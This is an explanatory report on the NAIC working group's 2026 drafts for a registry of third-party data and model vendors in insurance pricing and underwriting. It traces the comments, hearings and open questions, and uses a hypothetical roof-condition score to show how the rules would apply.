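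At the March meeting, members noted that confidentiality could be a problem for a voluntary registry. Legal protection often depends on a regulator's examination powers or on a duty to submit the information, so it might not cover documents that a vendor provides voluntarily. Several members said that vendors might not feel safe sharing sensitive material without legislation. A state could therefore set up a registry without a new law but might need one to protect its contents.

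### Fifty regimes and the risk that vendors leave

Verisk calculated that separate state registration could produce more than 43,000 registrations, assuming that each of the roughly 800 start-ups at a 2025 insurance technology conference registered in 54 jurisdictions. The figure is only an illustration, since not all of those companies would sell covered products everywhere, but even a fraction of that number would strain departments that already lacked reviewers.

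The parties suggested several ways to reduce the work:

- Verisk and the American InsurTech Council pointed to the National Insurance Producer Registry, which handles agents' licensing across the states. Verisk also suggested that a vendor register only in its home state, with the others accepting the result.
- The Committee of Annuity Insurers preferred a central body like the Interstate Insurance Product Regulation Compact, which sets common product standards for 46 member states. That would take longer, because each state had to pass a law to join the compact.
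- ZestyAI wanted one package of documents that all states could use, with each free to ask more questions. It also asked for credit for the rating organization or equivalent licenses it holds in nearly every state.

The consumer representatives agreed with industry about a single national system, even though they wanted far more companies in it.

APCIA predicted that many vendors would decline to register and that the rest would charge more. It also worried that if a data supplier withdrew, insurers might have to retrain models already in use on other data or abandon them. The National Alliance of Life Companies, which represents smaller life and health insurers, said its members could not build such tools themselves and relied on start-ups that might leave the market because of compliance costs. It cited a 2025 list of 50 promising insurance technology companies, 60 percent of which were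 at an early stage.

These were forecasts, and the list of start-ups shows that many vendors are young but not that registration would drive them out. ZestyAI is evidence against the forecasts, since it had obtained licenses across the country and called the draft consistent with existing best practices. But a company that has already paid for those licenses loses little by registering, and ZestyAI is weaker evidence of how a large technology firm would respond if insurance is a small market for it.

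The American InsurTech Council proposed exempting vendors that serve only a few insurers, perhaps five to ten, or that do less than a quarter of their business in insurance. The consumer representatives opposed any exemption for small companies. They had the better argument on vendors with few customers, because even five customers could include some of the country's largest insurers.

Crockett, the working group's vice chair, said in February that the group did not intend to disturb the market. Commissioner Doug Ommen of Iowa hoped that a registration process open to all would help small insurers get access to vendors' models. Peter Kochenburger, the consumer advocate, questioned how the framework would stifle innovation and said regulators needed to be able to continue their existing oversight.

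### What the group agreed on 23 March

At the San Diego meeting, Lapham attributed the comments on the draft to misinterpretations of its intent, according to Carlton Fields' *Next Round of Testing*. He said the registry was meant to register the companies and connect them with regulators, without requiring them to submit models or datasets for review. Crockett confirmed this.

The commenters' reading had some basis in the draft, which made insurers wait until the state had accepted a vendor and let states demand particular models for review. Some participants at the meeting acknowledged that the draft's language seemed more heavy-handed than its stated intent, and Lapham said the drafters would change it.

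The group agreed that registration should focus on vendors' governance and that the first version should cover only pricing and underwriting. The NAIC's official summary adds that this first step should create a consistent national framework. Members said they should start with pricing and underwriting because vendors' models were most common and most consequential there, states already had experience with such filings, and each rate filing now contained more models and more complex ones. They also saw little sense in separating the two functions, since a model that calculates a customer's score in effect helps set the price, whatever the insurer calls it.

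The discussion of governance covered testing and documentation, but members also asked whether a vendor would stay in business long enough to support the products that insurers had built around its model. They were particularly concerned about life insurance, where losing a vendor might eventually affect an insurer's solvency.

Verisk and NAMIC had asked for the narrower scope. The American InsurTech Council had wanted to narrow it further, to property and casualty insurance only, while ACLI had wanted to include claims. The consumer representatives did not get the broader coverage they had argued for, although members left open the possibility of adding claims, marketing and fraud detection later.

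The group kept data vendors in scope, although ACLI, NAMIC and LexisNexis had wanted them dropped. Lapham told the H Committee on 25 March that the registry would focus on the governance of both datasets and models. The group also did not follow New Hampshire's advice to do without registration. Foley & Lardner's *NAIC Spring 2026 Meeting* (2026) reported that regulators expected registration to remain, as a way to identify vendors and ensure minimum standards of governance.

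It was less clear who would run the registry. Stolyarov compared it to the NAIC's Quarterly Listing of Alien Insurers, a list of foreign insurers that states consult when local companies will not cover a risk. A state reviewing a rate filing could look up a vendor the same way. Mayer Brown's *US NAIC Spring 2026 National Meeting Highlights* (2026) reported that the group envisioned a central database maintained by the NAIC, but the minutes record no decision on that or on who would check the registrations.

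A state insurance department could use a governance registry to find out whom to ask about a wildfire score, but the insurer would still be responsible for the price. The minutes record no decision on what would happen to a vendor that registered and then refused to explain its model. The drafters were to consider whether registration should be compulsory or voluntary, whether to use a model law or a bulletin, and whether to have one central system or separate state systems. They were to return with a recommendation and a revised draft by summer.

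## The voluntary registry proposed in July 2026 and what followed

The working group discussed drafts in closed sessions on 9 April and 29 June, then published its second draft on 8 July 2026 and allowed 28 days for comment. The December 2025 draft would have barred insurers from using an unregistered vendor's products. The new draft, which the NAIC presented as the first phase of a broader framework, only encouraged vendors to register, and it was limited to pricing and underwriting in property and casualty insurance. Lapham explained it on a public call on 16 July, and commenters responded at a hearing in Columbus, Ohio, on 12 August. NAIC's *Innovation, Cybersecurity, and Technology (H) Committee Aug. 14, 2026, Minutes* (2026) contains the minutes of both.

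In a hypothetical example, a home insurer buys a roof-condition score from a company that has no insurance license. The company's software uses aerial photographs to rate each roof from 1 (failing) to 10 (new). The insurer charges 20 percent more for a house that scores 2 or 3 and refuses to insure a house that scores 1.

### Which companies the draft covered

The draft defined four kinds of vendor, none of which could be a licensee or carry the insurance risk itself.

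| | Pricing | Underwriting |
|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | Develops, maintains or distributes a model built to produce rates, premiums or rating factors | Develops, maintains or distributes a model designed to guide or automate decisions to accept, decline or change the terms of a risk |
| Data vendor | Supplies information that feeds a pricing model or helps someone choose its inputs | Supplies information that feeds an underwriting model or otherwise informs underwriting decisions |

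One company could fit several of these descriptions. If the roof company built its software to predict claims for use in pricing, the software is a pricing model. If the score only describes the roof, and the insurer's own model uses it to set a price, the score looks more like pricing data, which under the draft includes the output of other vendors' models. Model vendors would have to document their assumptions, limitations and validation, while data vendors would document things like accuracy and completeness. A company that sold a machine-learning score as data might therefore tell regulators less about the software, unless regulators treated the company as both kinds of vendor.

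Regulators also disagreed about whether tier placement, which sorts customers into groups, counts as pricing or underwriting. The draft listed it under underwriting. David Dahl of Oregon said on the July call that tiering is usually pricing, and Gennady Stolyarov said Nevada treats it that way even when the tier decides which company in an insurance group insures the customer. The draft would cover a vendor of tiering models either way, but states might expect to see its model in different filings.

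The December draft had excluded government agencies from its definition of a third party. The July definitions had no such exclusion, and they covered companies that only compile or distribute information for use in pricing. Resellers of driving records, which Verisk had wanted to exempt, therefore appear to be data vendors. In August, Laura Panesso of Verisk asked for the definition of "licensee" to be restored. The drafters had dropped it, although all four definitions depend on it.

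The draft did not mention general-purpose AI. If the roof company analyzed its photographs with a general image model rented from a large technology firm, that firm would probably not count as a model vendor, because it did not build the model to set insurance prices. The roof company would still have to document its own product, including the image model, which it may not fully understand.

The data definitions leave more doubt, because they cover suppliers to unlicensed companies as well as to insurers. A regulator could argue that the technology firm supplies the description of each roof, while the firm could reply that it rents out a tool and the roof company produces the descriptions. The firm's reading seems more natural, since a data vendor must supply information for use in pricing or underwriting, and a general supplier may not know about that use.

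Microsoft had asked for roughly this exemption in its comments on the first draft. The July wording would meet most of that request, though "distributes" might still cover an online marketplace that offers insurers another company's underwriting model. If an insurer's staff asked a general chatbot whether to insure a house, the chatbot's supplier would probably fall outside the model definitions, and the insurer alone would be responsible for the decision.

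### What the registry would contain

To register under the draft, the roof company would give the NAIC its contact details, legal entity, ownership, responsible officers and a list of the insurers that had bought its products. It would also describe how it governs its models and data, in line with the Model Bulletin and the NAIC's principles on AI. For a model, it would document the purpose, assumptions, inputs, limitations, performance and validation. For data, it would describe the accuracy, completeness, timeliness, representativeness and source, and how it finds and fixes gaps.

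The company should also explain how people can see and correct their records, as a homeowner who replaced the roof after the aerial survey would want to do. However, the draft still contained no procedure for disputes.

Regulators could look up which insurers used the score in their state. They could also ask the company for the same kinds of records as under the December draft, such as validation results and change logs. The company would commit to answering their questions "within specified timeframes", but the draft did not set any.

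The July draft dropped the step in which reviewers approved a vendor's governance program. On the July call, Scott Kosnoff of the law firm Faegre Drinker asked whether the NAIC would judge the quality of the documents or only check that they were there. Lapham said that was undecided and depended partly on how much review work states were comfortable giving to NAIC staff. Anthony Habayeb of the company Monitaur thought the draft described a repository more than a review process, and Lapham agreed.

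Eric Ellsworth, the consumer advocate, asked about data companies that had none of these controls. Lapham assumed that companies would need them to register but acknowledged that the draft did not address this. In March he had told the H Committee that a registry would let regulators verify consistent national standards of governance, according to NAIC's *2026 Summer National Meeting* (2026), but the July draft did not assign anyone to do the verifying. An analyst who found the roof company in the registry could learn whom to call but could not assume that anyone had assessed its controls.

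Registered vendors would update their documents every year and, as in the December draft, report material changes to a model or dataset. If the roof company retrained its software and a thousand roofs dropped from 4 to 3, those homeowners would pay 20 percent more even though the insurer's rating plan had not changed. The proposal still did not define "material," and several letters asked for an objective test. A test based on how many customers' prices change would require the vendor to know where each insurer sets its thresholds. Counting how many scores change would be easier, but it would miss small changes that cross a threshold.

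Lapham said vendors would have to send these notices in a timely manner, but the draft still set no deadline.

### Refusing to register and refusing to answer

The insurer would continue to file its rates and underwriting rules under state law. If it used the roof score, the score "must be filed" too, either in the insurer's filing or in a separate one from the vendor, whichever the regulator requested. Lapham described the filing of vendors' products as an additional requirement. But the draft also stated that it did not change any state's requirements for filing data and models. It is hard to see how both provisions could hold in a state that does not now collect underwriting models.

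If the roof company declined to register, the insurer could keep using the score, because the draft set no penalty for not registering. The company would also seem to avoid the annual attestation and the notices of changes, since vendors would submit both through the registry. But a regulator reviewing the insurer's rates could still ask for the validation results. If the company withheld them, the regulator could prohibit all insurers from using the score for any property and casualty product in the state. Registered vendors would face the same sanction for withholding information.

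A vendor could safely ignore the registry but would risk a ban by ignoring a regulator's questions. A ban would also force an insurer using the vendor's score to remove it from its rates and file new ones, even if the insurer had pressed the vendor to cooperate.

APCIA called the July draft a meaningful improvement but questioned whether the registry would be voluntary in practice. It said insurers should not lose useful tools because a vendor declined to participate or to disclose proprietary information to regulators. The draft already allowed insurers to use unregistered vendors. Protecting insurers' access to tools when a vendor withholds information would be a much larger concession, because it would remove the draft's only sanction.

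Bryan Rehor of ZestyAI, which supported most of the draft, made a narrower proposal. He wanted a materiality threshold, written notice and time for the vendor to fix the problem before a ban. Those steps would prevent a minor or accidental lapse from disrupting every insurer that used the product, while still letting the regulator act against a vendor that kept refusing. APCIA also asked for transition periods and rules for models already in use, which the draft did not provide.

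It is less obvious why a vendor would join. The Automotive Education & Policy Institute raised this question on the July call, and Lapham said the incentive would probably come from insurers that saw an advantage in registered vendors. The institute then asked why registration should not be mandatory if it benefited both insurers and regulators. Scott Harrison of the American InsurTech Council said at the August hearing that the benefit to vendors was unclear. A registered vendor could submit its documents once for many states, but it would take on duties that an unregistered competitor could avoid.

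In August, Michael McKenney of Pennsylvania repeated the main argument for a voluntary registry, that regulators could start it without legislation. He added that new laws might not be uniform across the states. Another NAIC group faced the same difficulty the next day while discussing privacy rules. Elizabeth Kelleher Dwyer of Rhode Island asked how the group could impose direct requirements on service providers when regulators lacked authority over them. Wes Bissett, speaking for independent agents, replied that legislatures could grant that authority.

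### The vendor's attestation and the insurer's duties

Insurers stayed "fully responsible" for obeying insurance law, and the NAIC draft listed five duties, largely carried over from December. In the example they would work as follows:

1. The insurer assesses whether the score suits the houses it covers and the way it plans to use the score.
2. It validates, tests and monitors the score, for instance by checking whether houses with low scores really produce more roof claims.
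3. It makes sure that purchased data is complete, accurate and appropriate enough, perhaps by inspecting a sample of roofs.
4. It complies with the laws on pricing, underwriting, unfair trade practices and unfair discrimination.
5. It keeps contract terms that give it and its regulators access to the necessary information. (The draft has "contacts", but Lapham's explanation on the July call shows that it means contract terms.)

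McKenney said at the August hearing that the registry would let vendors give regulators information while keeping it confidential from insurers. That would help the roof company protect its methods, but it would make the second and fifth duties harder to meet. The insurer could test the scores against its own claims without seeing the software, but it could not check the training data or explain an odd result unless its contract gave it more access than McKenney's arrangement suggests. The problem is worst in states that cannot approve a vendor's filing separately. There the department would treat the vendor's documents as part of the insurer's filing and expect the insurer to show that the resulting rates were actuarially sound, possibly using documents it had never seen.

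If registered, the roof company would still make an annual attestation, now signed by a senior leader with technical expertise and authority over governance. The promise about legal compliance, which had concerned the governance program in December, applied in the July wording to the data and models themselves in every state where insurers used them. This made the promise harder to keep.

The roof company could truthfully attest that its software did not use a homeowner's race or income, but it would have trouble attesting that the score was lawful in every state. One insurer might use the score to give a small discount and another to cancel policies. Rehor and Panesso raised this objection at the hearing, and Panesso suggested that vendors attest to having reviewed their products in conjunction with the applicable laws.

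Wanchin Chou of Connecticut defended the attestation, arguing that vendors should sign off on what they develop because vendors and insurers have many more staff than regulators do. Chou's argument justifies making vendors answer for their own work but does not show that they can vouch for their customers' work. Rehor accepted the need for an attestation and said a vendor could attest that the product it licensed to an insurer was compliant. A more useful attestation would list facts the vendor knows, such as the variables in the model, the tests the vendor ran and the uses it designed the model for. Panesso's wording is easier to sign, but it would let a vendor review the law, reach the wrong conclusion and still have attested truthfully.

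The draft did not give a penalty for a false attestation or explain how one would affect the insurer's liability.

### Trade secrets and the June breach

The NAIC is not subject to any state's open records law and would treat what vendors put in the registry as confidential. Once it passed a document to a state, that state's records law would apply. If a vendor marked information as confidential, the NAIC would share it only with states that had the authority to keep it confidential. The drafters encouraged states to give vendors the same protection they give insurers and acknowledged that some might need new statutes to do so.

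In the example, the roof company marks its validation report as confidential. The registry gives the report to state A, which can protect it, but the NAIC withholds it from state B, which cannot. State B still has to review the insurer's rates, so its analyst asks the company for the report directly. Despite the NAIC's commitment, the company must then either hand over the report and risk its publication or refuse and risk a ban. Rehor argued that a vendor should have no filing obligations in a state until the state gives vendors the same protection as insurers. This would give legislatures a reason to strengthen their protections, but until they did, the states with the weakest confidentiality laws would have the least access to models.

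Raymond Guzman of Maryland asked whether states could see one another's responses to vendors' filings, so that the rest could learn of one state's concern about a model. Lapham was not sure the framework provided for this. Such access would be one of the more practical benefits of a shared system, though each exchange would raise the same question about the receiving state's records law.

Legal confidentiality also does not prevent theft. In June 2026 a breach attributed to ShinyHunters, a hacking group, hit the NAIC system that assigns designations to insurers' investments. *NAIC extends private-rating deadlines as it recovers from June ShinyHunters breach* (Recamara, 2026) reports that the breach disrupted financial reporting across the industry and that some systems were still offline in late August. The vendor registry did not yet exist, so its contents could not have been exposed, but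 the breach is relevant because the draft contemplated that vendors might place confidential governance documents, data or models in one national system.

On 14 August, Michael Yaworsky, by then chair of the H Committee, responded to concerns about a different NAIC project, a planned portal through which insurers would report cyberattacks to several states at once. According to the NAIC minutes, he asked for a security review of the portal, with help from Commissioner Amanda Crawford of Texas, before the association's Executive Committee considered it. He also suggested a plain list of the NAIC's security commitments. The minutes record no similar request for the vendor registry, though vendors would have at least as much reason to want one. The NAIC could reduce the security risk by keeping only contacts and governance summaries in the registry and leaving detailed model files with the vendors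 until a state asked for them.

### The August hearing and the last documented step

The working group received 11 letters on the July draft, about half as many as on the first draft. Lapham told the H Committee that the commenters' main concerns were the attestation, confidentiality, whether registration was really voluntary, what counts as a material change, and duplication of existing state processes.

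Harrison and Lindsey Klarkowski of NAMIC pressed the last of these at the hearing. Harrison thought that an existing process for reviewing property and casualty rates and underwriting worked and that other states could adopt it. He also worried that a public registry would reveal which vendors insurers used. McKenney and Stolyarov replied that this information was already public. The draft gave regulators access and did not mention public access, so the drafters still had to decide who could see the registry.

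Klarkowski said that NAMIC's members had not reported trouble getting information from vendors, and asked the group to identify what was and was not working in the states before adding a framework. She noted that Arizona had created a category for data and model vendors similar to the one for advisory organizations. McKenney, however, said that Pennsylvania had 7,000 property and casualty rate filings and that insurers did not know the details of vendors' datasets and models. These accounts could both be true if insurers receive the information they request but do not request everything a regulator needs.

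Commissioner Doug Ommen of Iowa described a more specific problem with the existing routes. Vendors had been filing in his state as advisory organizations, although he did not think they were. He had to decide whether to revoke or deny their registrations, make them withdraw, or find an alternative. Chou asked NAMIC for a specific list of duplications and said states had improvised because there was no NAIC framework.

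Mary Block of Vermont objected to reopening the question of whether the project was needed. She said it had begun because industry and vendors complained about the lack of a uniform system. Conway had instead emphasized in 2024 that commissioners could not verify whether vendors' models were fair. A registry would help with the lack of uniformity by giving vendors one place to submit documents. Whether it would also help commissioners verify fairness depends on how many vendors join and how thoroughly anyone checks their submissions.

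The NAIC was also testing a tool for examining insurers' own use of AI, now called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement. Twelve states began a pilot in March 2026 that was to run through September. According to NAIC meeting papers, the states were using the tool in examinations of insurers' finances and treatment of customers, among other inquiries. Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning* reported that the pilot's scope was being broadened. In the roof example, an examiner could use the tool to ask how the insurer governs its AI, but the insurer could answer questions about the vendor's software only to the extent that it had the information. The H Committee's Big Data and Artificial Intelligence Working Group planned two rounds of public comment on a revised version and hoped to adopt it at the Fall National Meeting.

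Lapham hoped to have the vendor framework ready for possible adoption at the same meeting, but said that would depend on progress over the next three or four months. The drafters were to meet soon after the hearing to consider revisions. On 14 August the H Committee adopted the working group's report on its activities, which was not a vote on the framework.

The Fall National Meeting was scheduled for 14–17 November in Dallas, according to *NAIC Advances Capital, Solvency Measures at Summer Meeting* (2026), and the NAIC calendar listed a one-hour working group session on the morning of 16 November. A search in early December found no minutes, revised draft or record of a vote from that session. The committee's adoption of the August report is therefore the last documented step, and the July text is the latest known draft.
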